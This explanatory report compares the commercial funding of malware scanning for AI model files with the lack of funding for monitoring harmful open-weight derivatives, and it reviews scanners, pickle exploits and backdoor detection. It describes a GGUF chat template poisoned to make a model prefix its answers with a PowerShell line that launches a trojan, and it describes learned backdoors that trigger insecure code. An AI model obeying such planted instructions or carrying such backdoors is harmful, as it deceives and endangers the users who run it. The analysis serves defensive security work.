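# Why scanning AI model files for malware attracts commercial funding and monitoring dangerous model behavior does not

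## Two kinds of danger in a shared AI model

An open-weight AI model has weights that anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine the model's output. Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model unobserved on a private computer and can also alter it. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer controls, and users reach them only over the internet.

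Many people alter a shared model, and the resulting model is called a derivative. They may train the original further on new examples (fine-tuning), merge it with a second model, edit particular weights, or compress it to fit on a laptop by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). An uncensored model is a derivative altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A redistribution is a repackaged copy of someone else's model, often a compressed one. The company 10a Labs (2026) finds in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that the producers who remove the refusals are mostly different people from the redistributors who convert the resulting models for ordinary computers.

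People publish and download models on websites called model hubs. The largest is Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, with over 200,000 companies among its customers and visitors. Each model sits in a repository, a shared folder that holds the weights, settings, a description page and sometimes scripts.

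To save a model in a file, a program has to serialize it, which means writing it in a form that another program can load. File formats differ in what else they can contain. Pickle, a format from the programming language Python, can hold instructions as well as numbers, and Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file. Hugging Face warns on its *Third-party scanner* page that sharing models in pickle is potentially dangerous, and the company developed a safer format, safetensors. Another common format, GGUF, is popular with people who run language models at home. A GGUF file starts with a header and a table of settings, followed by the weights in blocks called tensors.

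### Malware for the downloader

On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a file twice. The scan could also have missed malware in other formats, such as pickle, because it covered only GGUF models.

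Two of the five came from a campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k. Each carried a remote access trojan, a Windows program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The attacker had attached it after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the usual software never reads, so the model loaded and answered as normal. The trojan could not start by itself from there, so the attacker needed a way to launch it. GGUF files contain a chat template, a small piece of code that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model receives. Some days after uploading the models, the attacker rewrote both templates to add an instruction, hidden from the user, to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who copied that line and ran it would unpack the trojan from the model file and launch it.

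Hugging Face has since blocked all five models, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026). The people at risk were those who downloaded the models, and the attack depended on their not knowing what was in the files.

### Help for a user who means harm

The other danger does not have to be hidden. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, by the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), describes a derivative of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The derivative's page on the hub advertises it as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers say that in their tests it produced working ransomware, tools for guessing passwords by brute force, and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Someone who downloads this model to break into other people's computers gets what the page advertises, and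 the harm falls on the owners of those computers, who may never have heard of GLM or Hugging Face.

The makers' claims are advertising, but tests of GLM-5.3, the model they started from, provide better evidence. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could write a successful exploit for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request after Anthropic's researchers removed its safety restrictions. Neither result measures the derivative on the hub, but they make it plausible that such a derivative would be of some use to an attacker.

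It is harder to decide what to do about a model like this than about a trojan. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October the company took down one GLM-5.3 derivative that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, but it left similar ones up and did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why. A model without refusals is not necessarily designed for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says that removal "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. People who test the security of systems with the owner's permission also have reason to want a model that will write an exploit, while nobody has a comparable reason to want a hidden trojan in a chat model.

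One download can carry both dangers. The two Mir2k models were uncensored, which presumably helped lure people into downloading them. Düzgün offers a free tool that removes the trojan and the poisoned template and rebuilds the file without changing its weights. The cleaned copy no longer threatens its owner's computer, but it will still help the owner attack other people's computers as readily as the original would.

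### Scanning files and monitoring behavior

Düzgün's tool does model-file scanning, which means inspecting a model's files for code or hidden data that would harm whoever loads or runs the model. The inspection has to cover more than the weights. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository posing as an OpenAI release. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), traces the attack to an accompanying script that fetched a password-stealing program. Much of this scanning is automatic. Hugging Face runs every file on the hub through a malware scanner each time an uploader changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page.

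Behavioral monitoring means repeatedly finding published derivatives and testing whether they produce or assist harm. For each one, somebody has to notice that it exists, get it running, give it relevant requests and judge the answers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, citing the number of models, the variety of their designs and the constant arrival of new ones.

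Companies already test their own models and products. Developers usually test a model before release, while monitoring examines what other people have made from it since. Some developers try to anticipate those derivatives by training their own model toward harm and seeing how harmful it becomes. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found such a test reported for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, though other developers may have run tests without publishing them. Even a published test can only predict how derivatives will behave, because most of them don't exist when the test is run.

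Monitoring also differs from the filters on a running service. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users type and what the model returns, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because people download it and run their own copies. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Anyone running a downloaded copy can switch off the filters that came with it and keep the copy whatever the developer later decides.

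### The funding puzzle

Companies such as JFrog and Protect AI (now part of Palo Alto Networks) scan the models on Hugging Face for malicious code and sell related products to businesses. No comparable business tracks which derivative models will help with cyberattacks, abuse or other harm to outsiders. The proposed explanation is that malware hurts the downloader, who will pay to avoid it, whereas dangerous behavior mostly hurts people who are not customers. This explanation needs testing, since behavioral monitoring might also lack funding because it is difficult, expensive or hard to turn into a clear verdict.

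### Three meanings of "backdoor"

Scanning companies promise to find "backdoors", which can make it seem that they already check for dangerous behavior. The word has three meanings in this field, but none fits the GLM-5.3 derivative, which openly does what its page advertises.

In the oldest sense, a backdoor is code that gives an attacker remote access to a computer. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a case from 2024. A new user uploaded a model in a pickle-based file, and loading it connected the computer to an outside server and gave that server command-line access. JFrog let a decoy machine containing fake secrets connect, but no commands arrived before the connection dropped a day later. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher, but the code would have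 worked just as well for a criminal.

"Backdoor" can also mean a change to the model's structure, called an architectural backdoor. A neural network passes its input through a series of operations, and an attacker can add a second route from input to output that stays idle until the input contains a trigger. *PAIT ONNX 200*, an entry in Palo Alto Networks' public threat catalog, gives the example of a bank whose model reads cheques. An attacker who controlled the extra route could change the amount the bank credits. Because the backdoor consists of added operations, an inspector can look for it in a diagram of the network without running the model.

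A learned backdoor is harmful behavior trained into the weights that appears only when a trigger is present. The attacker trains the model on examples that pair the trigger with a chosen response. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2019 paper on image classifiers, and follows it into language models. Early triggers for text were particular words. Later ones can be a writing style or sentence structure, and the response can be code with an exploitable flaw. The file contains no malicious program and no additional route. Its weights are somewhat different from what they would otherwise have been, but that is true of any model that someone has trained further. The usual victim is the deployer, the organization that runs the model in its own product or operations. A learned backdoor therefore usually harms the same party as malware does, even though finding one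 requires studying the model's behavior.

The file scanners claim to find remote-access code. Palo Alto Networks also claims to find architectural backdoors in files of the ONNX format, which stores a model as a graph of operations, and Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* announced a similar check for a format used by Google's TensorFlow software. A positive result does not prove an attack. In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' scanner reported an architectural backdoor in a robotics model uploaded by Nvidia, and its *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* report grades the finding "Suspicious". Because the model came from Nvidia's own account, a harmless branch in the design seems more likely than sabotage.

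Palo Alto Networks' claims about detecting learned backdoors are vague. Its *AI Model Security* page lists weights among the things the product inspects and backdoors among the things it finds. Its *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security* datasheet adds "poisoned data" and gives the example of a fraud-detection model that has been tampered with to skip checks, which it says "architecture and serialization inspection" would catch. That method would find an added path in the model's architecture or a piece of added code, but it is hard to see how it would find a behavior that exists only in the weights. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls static code analysis, which examines code without running it, ill-suited to finding such behavior.

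Finding learned backdoors is still largely a research problem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents its results as groundwork for a practical scanner. The method relies on models memorizing some of their training data, so a suspect model may output the trigger when left to generate text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried that step on a model with a planted backdoor concerning Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it. The trial covered a single backdoor and very short outputs, and the trigger was an obsessive way of talking, which a model is less likely to repeat word for word than a fixed phrase.

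## How a model file is scanned for malicious code

Malicious code is easier to find than a learned backdoor because the download must contain it in a form that a computer can execute. Most scanning effort goes into the pickle file format. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) searched about 706,000 Hugging Face models and found 91 malicious ones, 76 of which used pickle or a closely related format.

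### What happens when a pickle loads

A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild a saved object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page begins with the example of saving the sentence "data I want to share with a friend". The resulting file has five instructions, none of which can do any harm. One holds the sentence, and the other four handle routine tasks, such as giving the format version and marking the end of the file.

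Rebuilding a model from a file often requires a function from a software library. Pickle therefore has an instruction, GLOBAL, that imports a function by name, and another, REDUCE, that calls it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary case, in which a library rebuilds a block of weights by calling its own function for reading them from a file. But the two instructions can also import and call other functions on the computer, including Python's `exec`, which runs a piece of text as a program.

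Hugging Face demonstrates the attack with a harmless payload. The demonstration starts from a pickle holding the text "my friend needs to know this" and inserts a few instructions at the front. Loading the altered file then goes as follows:

1. GLOBAL imports `exec` and puts it on the stack, a pile of items waiting for use.
2. The next instructions add a one-line program, stored as text, that prints "you've been pwned !".
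3. REDUCE takes both items off the stack and calls `exec` on the text, so the message appears on the screen.
4. The remaining instructions rebuild the original text and return it as usual.

The person who loaded the file still gets the text they wanted, and in a real attack no message would alert them. An attacker would replace the print command with one that, for example, steals passwords or connects the computer to an outside server, as in the 2024 case that JFrog found. A pickle can only name functions that the victim's computer already has, because it cannot contain its own. Every attack of this kind therefore has to import something, and a scanner can check those imports.

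### Reading the instructions without running them

Python includes a module, pickletools, that lists a pickle's instructions without carrying them out. Hugging Face uses it to collect the imports in each uploaded pickle, shows them on the hub next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. In the demonstration above, the suspicious import is `exec`. The company warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

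Picklescan, the open-source program behind this check, compares a file's imports with a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, works in much the same way and reads more formats. McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, tried it on a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. ModelScan reported "No issues found" for the clean file. He then added a command that reads the user's stored Google Cloud credentials. The altered model still made the expected prediction, but ModelScan reported a critical problem. McRee adapted the exercise from Protect AI's tutorial, so it shows how the tool works but does not test its accuracy.

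A scanner that checks for a list of dangerous imports misses any that aren't on the list. The security company Trail of Bits argues that a complete list would have to include virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. Its own scanner, Fickling, instead uses a list of permitted imports and flags everything else (*Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). This makes it hard for a new attack to get past the scanner, but Fickling also flags harmless models that use functions missing from the list.

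Hugging Face also runs a conventional antivirus program, ClamAV, on uploaded files. Hugging Face's documentation says ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks, but that page seems out of date. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since announced a version that also looks for threats specific to AI models.

### The getattr false alarm

JFrog designed its scanner to address the complaint that import lists raise too many alarms. In a blog post announcing its partnership with Hugging Face, JFrog (2025) says that other scanners stop once they discover that a file contains code. JFrog's scanner then extracts the code and decompiles it, turning the compact stored form back into something close to readable source. It rewrites the result in a standard form so that it can examine each function call together with its arguments. Finally, it discards findings that turn out to be harmless.

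The company's main example is a test file that an unknown user uploaded under the name `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl` ("FP" stands for false positive). The other scanners on the hub marked it unsafe because of a single line:

`getattr(Detect, 'forward')`

`getattr` is a standard Python function that fetches a part of an object by name. Here it fetches `forward` from `Detect`, a component of YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images. `forward` is the function that passes data through the component, so the line only retrieves something the model needs to work.

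Lists of dangerous imports include `getattr` because, with certain arguments, it can fetch the function that runs operating system commands. A scanner has to read the arguments as well as the name to distinguish this use from a harmless one.

JFrog sells a scanner that claims to avoid this mistake, so it had reason to pick a striking example, but academic work supports JFrog's point. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses of `getattr` in the models they examined, none of them malicious. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, looked at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 21 pickle files that Hugging Face labeled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were YOLO models using `getattr`. JFrog had joined the hub's scanners in March 2025, so the older warnings evidently remained alongside its more careful ones.

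Two academic tools from 2026 go further in judging code by its context. DITTO, built by Qin and colleagues, works through a pickle's instructions but records the risky imports and calls instead of performing them. It removes the routine steps and uses a language model to judge whether the rest fits the normal process of rebuilding a model. ModelShield, described in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), runs the model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It raises an alarm only when those requests match one of 195 harmful patterns, such as reading a file of credentials and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

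### Other formats

Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets a model's author include a Lambda layer, a step that runs the author's own Python code. The file stores this code in compiled form, and it can run when someone loads or uses the model. According to JFrog, other scanners marked any model with a Lambda layer as "suspicious" without looking at the code. More than 28,000 models on Hugging Face carried that label in March 2025, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. The label also appeared on a model whose Lambda layer opens the Windows calculator, which researchers traditionally do to prove that they could have run any command. Users have little reason to take the label seriously when it covers both kinds of model.

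In ONNX and TensorFlow files, a scanner can search the graph of operations for architectural backdoors or for operations that read and write files. Ordinary models contain some of the same operations. Ali and Case tried ModelScan and another free scanner, ModelAudit, on TensorFlow attacks and did not count either tool's warnings as detections, because both tools gave the same warnings for harmless models.

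Opinions about which formats are safe have changed quickly. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF and ONNX as secure against code injection, as far as anyone knew at the time. By March 2025, JFrog had listed GGUF among the formats that can run code while a model produces an answer, and ONNX as vulnerable to architectural backdoors. The Mir2k attack relied on code in the chat templates of GGUF files.

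Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids most of these problems because its files hold only the weights. It has no equivalent of GLOBAL or REDUCE, so an uploader cannot make the loading program import or call a function of their choosing. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has also undergone independent security audits.

The protection covers only the safetensors file, however, and a repository can hold other files. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle version in the repository. People who fine-tune a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found did its damage through a script, so no choice of weight format would have prevented it.

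Pickle seems to be in decline. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues put the share at 9.3%, but they counted only popular repositories less than a year old and checked doubtful files more carefully, so the two figures aren't comparable. Even if newer models use pickle less, older pickle models remain in heavy use.

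Someone who has to load a pickle can also use a restricted loader, which blocks calls to any function outside an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has used one by default since version 2.6. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, this loader blocked all 84 malicious files, but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. Some libraries turn it off so that their models will load, and their users must then rely on scanners.

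### How often scanners are right

Protect AI reported that by April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is roughly one flagged model for every 27 repositories. Protect AI sells protection, so it has an interest in publishing a large number. It also treats any code that can run as a risk, whatever its purpose, on the grounds that attackers can make harmful code look innocent, which means the number of issues is not a count of attacks.

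JFrog came to the hub later and had the opposite interest, since its selling point is fewer false alarms. In its blog post, JFrog says that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives. In a press release on the same day, JFrog (2025) makes a different claim with the same figure, that its scanner eliminates more than 96% of other scanners' false positives. It also says it found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on Hugging Face had identified, "based on our evaluation", so JFrog itself judged both that the models were malicious and that its competitors had missed them.

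The independent evidence supports JFrog on false alarms. Ali and Case ran four free scanners over 10,000 models and inspected every model that any of them flagged. Of the 565 flagged models, 557 (98.6%) were harmless, which is close to what JFrog reported. However, pooling the alarms of four scanners makes the result look worse than it would for any one scanner, and the test did not include the commercial products.

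Such results are hard to avoid when real attacks are so rare. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800, over three months at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of the hub. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 models uploaded in the spring of 2026, or about one in 2,600. At that rate, a scanner that caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would raise about 25 false alarms for each malicious model.

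Most of the malicious models probably don't come from criminals either. By August 2026 Ali and Case had found another 105, for a total of 146, but they describe only four of them as real-world malware. Many of the rest were presumably tests and demonstrations. One of the four posed as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10 kilobytes and contained a command that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. None of the platform's scanners detected it during its three days on the hub, and users downloaded it 108 times.

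Several teams have tested individual scanners on files they already knew to be malicious or harmless. The table gives the main results. Ali and Case used the 336 files that Kellas and colleagues had assembled. Qin and colleagues used nearly all of those files and added several hundred more.

| Scanner | Test by | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
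| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | Ali and Case | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Picklescan | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Ali and Case | 100% | 97.6% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| ModelAudit | Ali and Case | 36.1% | 2.4% |
| ModelShield | Ali and Case (its makers) | 0% | 44.0% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues (its makers) | 0.7% | 0% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. Fickling missed nearly everything in one test and almost nothing in the other, although the two shared most of their malicious files. The teams probably ran the program and read its output differently. Qin and colleagues also counted only the files that each scanner finished scanning, and ModelScan finished only 79% of the files. On the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on the hub, ModelScan caught 29%, picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. That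 set was selected using ModelShield, so the comparison was bound to favor it.

All three teams compared existing scanners with a tool of their own. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) did not include one in *Beyond F1*, though a scanning system at eBay, where they work, prompted the study. They built 135 groups of artificial files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan made no mistakes, but it reached a verdict on only 49.6% of the groups. ModelAudit reached a verdict on every group and caught all the malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Many of the harmless files contained unusual code on purpose, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary models should be lower.

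A company choosing between these tools has to decide whether missed malware or false alarms would be worse for it. A bank that loads a few dozen models a year can have an engineer investigate every warning, but a hub with millions of models has too many to check this way. The hub's users also learn to ignore warning labels that are usually wrong.

### Why the task suits a product

Despite these errors, scanning is practical to sell, partly because the file being inspected doesn't change. A program can compute a hash from the file, a short code that in practice only exact copies share. A scanning company can store its verdict under that hash and apply it to every identical copy. Renaming a file doesn't change its contents, and when Lan and colleagues renamed malicious files, all 15 repeat scans gave the same verdict as before.

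Protect AI's traffic shows how often a scan result can be reused. In the 30 days before its April 2025 report, the company answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, about fifty times the number of model versions it had ever scanned. It reports a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. This is the time to answer a request from the hub, presumably by looking up a stored result in most cases, not the time to scan a file. Hugging Face says its malware scan can take up to a few minutes. In Ali and Case's measurements, the median scan took 0.06 seconds with Fickling, 2.3 seconds with ModelScan and 12.3 seconds with ModelShield.

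Even the slowest of these is fast enough to run on a large scale. Ali and Case calculate that one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day. At that pace, 23 copies could scan all of Hugging Face's roughly 3.3 million public models in a month, not counting download time and very large files.

According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* page, the company scans Hugging Face every few hours and adds any malicious models it finds to a database. Another JFrog product can then block a customer's employees from downloading those models. JFrog scans each file once, however many customers it has.

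A stored verdict can go out of date because scanners are updated to detect new attacks. Protect AI added four detection modules in the six months after it began scanning the hub in October 2024, and outside researchers sent it more than 200 reports of weaknesses in model files through a bounty program. Maintaining the detection rules is a continuing expense, but it benefits every customer.

It also helps that buyers broadly agree on what they want to keep out. Hardly anyone wants a model that sends their passwords to a stranger, and a scanning company can warn about one without knowing what the customer will use it for. The disagreements are over borderline cases, such as code inside model weights, which Hugging Face says "is not always malicious" but Protect AI flags anyway.

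Researchers' demonstrations are also hard to classify. Of the 37 malicious files that ModelShield missed in the table, 16 only printed a message. When Qin and colleagues replaced the language model in DITTO with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO let through 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations of this sort. Letting them through is an error only if "malicious" includes code that shows how harm could be done without doing any.

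Software can do nearly all of the checking, and an engineer who doubts a warning can read the flagged line to see what it would do. JFrog shows customers the decompiled code behind a warning, and DITTO reports the steps that led to its verdict.

### What a clean result leaves open

A clean result means the scanner found no harmful code in the parts of the download it could read. Lan and colleagues' figures show how large the unread part can be. Better software could read the rest, and new versions of these tools come out often.

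Better code scanning would not detect behavior that exists only in the weights. An uncensored model in safetensors format should pass every check described here, and rightly, because it poses no threat to the computer that loads it.

A learned backdoor should pass too. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, and uploads it as a safetensors file. DITTO would have nothing to examine, because it looks only for attacks that take place while a pickle loads. ModelShield, which runs the model in isolation on an artificial input, would not help either, because it monitors the model's system calls but does not assess its answer. Even if the input contained the trigger phrase, the model would only produce text, as any language model does.

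## How scanning companies make money

Anyone can read scan results for free on Hugging Face's public model pages. The scanning companies make their money by selling businesses software that blocks unsafe models, applies the customer's security rules, scans private models and shows the evidence behind a warning.

### The partnerships with Hugging Face

Protect AI's scanner joined Hugging Face's hub in October 2024, and JFrog's joined in March 2025. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, followed in October 2025, and Cisco scans the hub's public files with ClamAV. None of the companies' announcements mentions a payment between the scanning company and Hugging Face. Businesses often keep such terms private, so there may still be payments, but both sides could want the arrangements described in the announcements even without them.

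Hugging Face gets scanning that it would otherwise have to develop and run itself. Cisco says it will "provide the platform and scanning", which suggests that Cisco also pays for the computing. Protect AI (2024) made Hugging Face a "top tier partner" in huntr, its bounty program for outside researchers. In JFrog's press release (2025), Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, says the scans will also bring developers "greater peace of mind". Hugging Face has corporate customers, so it has a commercial reason to look safe.

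Scanning companies get publicity on the hub where potential customers already look for models. JFrog promised in a press release that a "JFrog Certified" checkmark would show users which models are safer. Users can look up Protect AI's warnings in Insights DB, the company's public database of scan reports. VirusTotal (2025) links each of its warnings to a full report on its own site. The hub also gives the companies millions of real files to test and improve their scanners on.

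### Protect AI's Guardian

Protect AI sells Guardian, the same scanner it runs on the hub. Free users see the scanner's warnings and can browse Insights DB, which includes a list of models that Protect AI considers safe. The warnings do not stop anyone from downloading a model. Only paying customers get automatic blocking, and they can also have Guardian keep any model that fails their security rules out of their production systems.

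A large organization has more reason than an individual to pay for a control that works even when people ignore warnings. Someone who downloads a model at home can read the warning and decide what to do. A bank with a thousand developers cannot count on all of them to read it, and one careless download could expose the whole bank to malware.

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025) says the technology and staff would move into Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' product for securing AI systems. Customers can scan a Hugging Face model there by entering its address, and can choose a particular version, leave out some files and attach up to 50 labels, for example to record that the model is for production use (Palo Alto Networks, *Scan a Hugging Face Model*). These features help a company track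 which models it has checked and what it uses them for.

Customers can also scan models they have never published. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records will usually want to keep the result private. Prisma AIRS cannot directly access private Hugging Face repositories, so the customer downloads the model and scans the local copy.

Free and paid users benefit from much of the same research. When someone uses huntr to report a new way to hide code in a model file, Protect AI updates Guardian to detect it, and the scans on Hugging Face automatically get the same improvement. The company has to do this research for its paying customers anyway, so extending it to the public costs relatively little.

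### JFrog's Catalog and Curation

JFrog's main product is Artifactory, a store in which a company keeps the software packages its developers use. Most of those packages come from public collections, and AI models are a recent addition. JFrog Curation keeps packages out of the store if they break rules the customer has written. The rules are based on details such as a package's age, version and security risk, which Curation gets from JFrog Catalog, a database of more than 4 million packages.

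JFrog gives an example of how these products could add to the free scans. A model called `zpbrent/transfo-xl` contained no obviously harmful code, and the hub marked it safe. But when a user loaded it, it tried to download and load a second, malicious model, `zpbrent/reuse`. JFrog says its scanner would flag the first model and Curation would block the download of the second. Curation would therefore protect a customer even if every scanner had missed the first model. JFrog chose the example to promote its products, but the reasoning is sound, because a user who never visited the second model's page would not see a warning label there.

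JFrog bundles this protection with other features. According to JFrog's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators for 2025, Curation is an optional addition to certain enterprise subscriptions. AI Catalog, which lets a company decide which models its staff may use, is an extension of Curation. Another optional addition, Advanced Security, detects malicious models and has about ten other functions, such as looking for passwords and keys that developers have left in their software by mistake.

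Model scanning is easier to sell to existing customers. JFrog had about 6,600 paying customers at the end of 2025, including 83 of the hundred largest US companies by revenue. Many already used JFrog to store and check other software, so it could offer them model scanning without finding new buyers. A startup that sold only model scanning would have to persuade each company to take on another supplier.

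JFrog can also point to benefits for buyers. It commissioned a study from the consultancy Forrester, which put the return on its security products at 282%. *What JFrog (FROG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Rich, 2026) reports that JFrog's chief executive, Shlomi Ben Haim, said the finance company Credit Karma had detected no supply chain attacks (attacks that reach a company through software it gets from someone else) since it installed Curation. Neither claim is strong evidence, since JFrog paid for the study and Credit Karma might have escaped attack anyway. But both are about benefits to the customer, as one would expect if businesses buy scanning to protect themselves.

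### What the accounts show

JFrog's accounts come closest to showing what model scanning earns. In its annual results, JFrog (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $531.8 million and attributes 7% of it, about $37 million, to a product group called Security Core. On the accompanying call with analysts, JFrog (2026) said the group consists of Advanced Security and Curation. It excludes Xray, an older product that checks packages for known flaws. Since JFrog's protection against malicious models comes mainly through these two Security Core products, $37 million is a rough upper limit on what the company earned directly from that protection in 2025.

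At the end of 2025, Security Core made up more than 10% of JFrog's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. It also accounted for 16% of the $566 million that customers had contracted to pay for future service, up from 12% a year earlier. The results do not show whether Security Core makes a profit. JFrog as a whole had an operating loss of $91.9 million in 2025 under standard accounting rules.

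Most of the $37 million probably had little to do with AI models. JFrog's chief financial officer, Ed Grabscheid, told analysts that attacks on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, had led more customers to buy the security products in late 2025. JFrog counted 177,000 new malicious packages on npm and 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, or about 360 packages for every model, according to BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks*. A company may well buy Curation because of the packages and treat protection from malicious models as a useful extra.

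The security products may also be worth more to JFrog than the revenue they bring in. Ben Haim said customers who added them went on to spend more on other parts of the platform. If so, the company could justify spending more on scanning than scanning earns.

JFrog has not yet said how much of its 2026 growth comes from security. Third-quarter revenue was $179.2 million, up 31% from a year earlier. The quarter included a multiyear, $76 million contract with a telecommunications company, and the contract covered more use of AI security products. Grabscheid declined to say how much revenue the contract would contribute, and Ben Haim said the company was not ready to publish figures on AI use. Rich reports that JFrog plans to give its 2026 security results at the end of the year.

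Globes' *JFrog stock jumps to new record after Q3 results* (2026) reports that JFrog's share price rose 35.3% in a day, valuing the company at $12.5 billion. But JFrog's business is mostly storing and distributing software, so the valuation shows little about the demand for model scanning.

Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI is clearer evidence of commercial interest, because Protect AI specialized in securing AI. But the deal also included tools for attacking a customer's AI systems to find their weaknesses and for protecting those systems while they run, so Palo Alto Networks was not paying for model scanning alone.

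CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings* gives another reason to buy a specialist company. The chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said the acquisition had helped prompt conversations about AI security. Palo Alto Networks had about 75,000 customers at the time, and any that became interested in AI security might also buy other products. The scanner could therefore be valuable to the company even if few customers bought it for its own sake.

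Direct sales of Palo Alto Networks' model scanner would be hard to spot in the company's accounts. The company reported revenue of $3.41 billion for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year. If the scanner earned as much as all of JFrog's Security Core did in 2025, it would account for about 0.3% of that.

Protect AI and HiddenLayer both grew as private, venture-backed startups, so they did not have to publish their sales. Their funding shows that investors expected businesses to pay for AI security, but it is weaker evidence of demand than sales would be. It also covers everything the two companies offered, including products unrelated to scanning model files.

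### Why Cisco and Google offer scanning for free

Cisco gives away much of its model scanning and charges for products that act on the results. Its ClamAV software is free and open source, and Cisco did not charge for the update that lets it detect malicious code in pickle files. Cisco also runs Cerberus, which inspects models as they arrive on Hugging Face and passes the results to Cisco's commercial security products. Customers of one of these, Secure Access, can use the results to stop their staff from downloading dangerous models.

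Cisco's Secure Access can also block models for reasons unrelated to malware. Customers can exclude models that have risky licenses or come from "politically sensitive regions". A company that uses a model with the wrong license could be sued. Like malware, these are risks to the business itself, and businesses will pay to avoid them.

Google has a different reason to offer free scanning, because it sells access to the data that scanning produces. Its VirusTotal service lets anyone submit a file and see the results from many antivirus programs, while security teams pay for fuller access to the data. That data becomes more useful as people submit more files, and VirusTotal says its partnership with Hugging Face will let it "expand our research into threats targeting AI models". VirusTotal can also keep its costs down by using free scanners that others have built, and it is adding support for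 two of them, picklescan and ModelScan.

Many free tools already scan public models, so a company would struggle to charge much just for reporting whether one contains malware. This helps explain why paid products focus on blocking models, enforcing company rules and scanning private models, none of which a public label can do.

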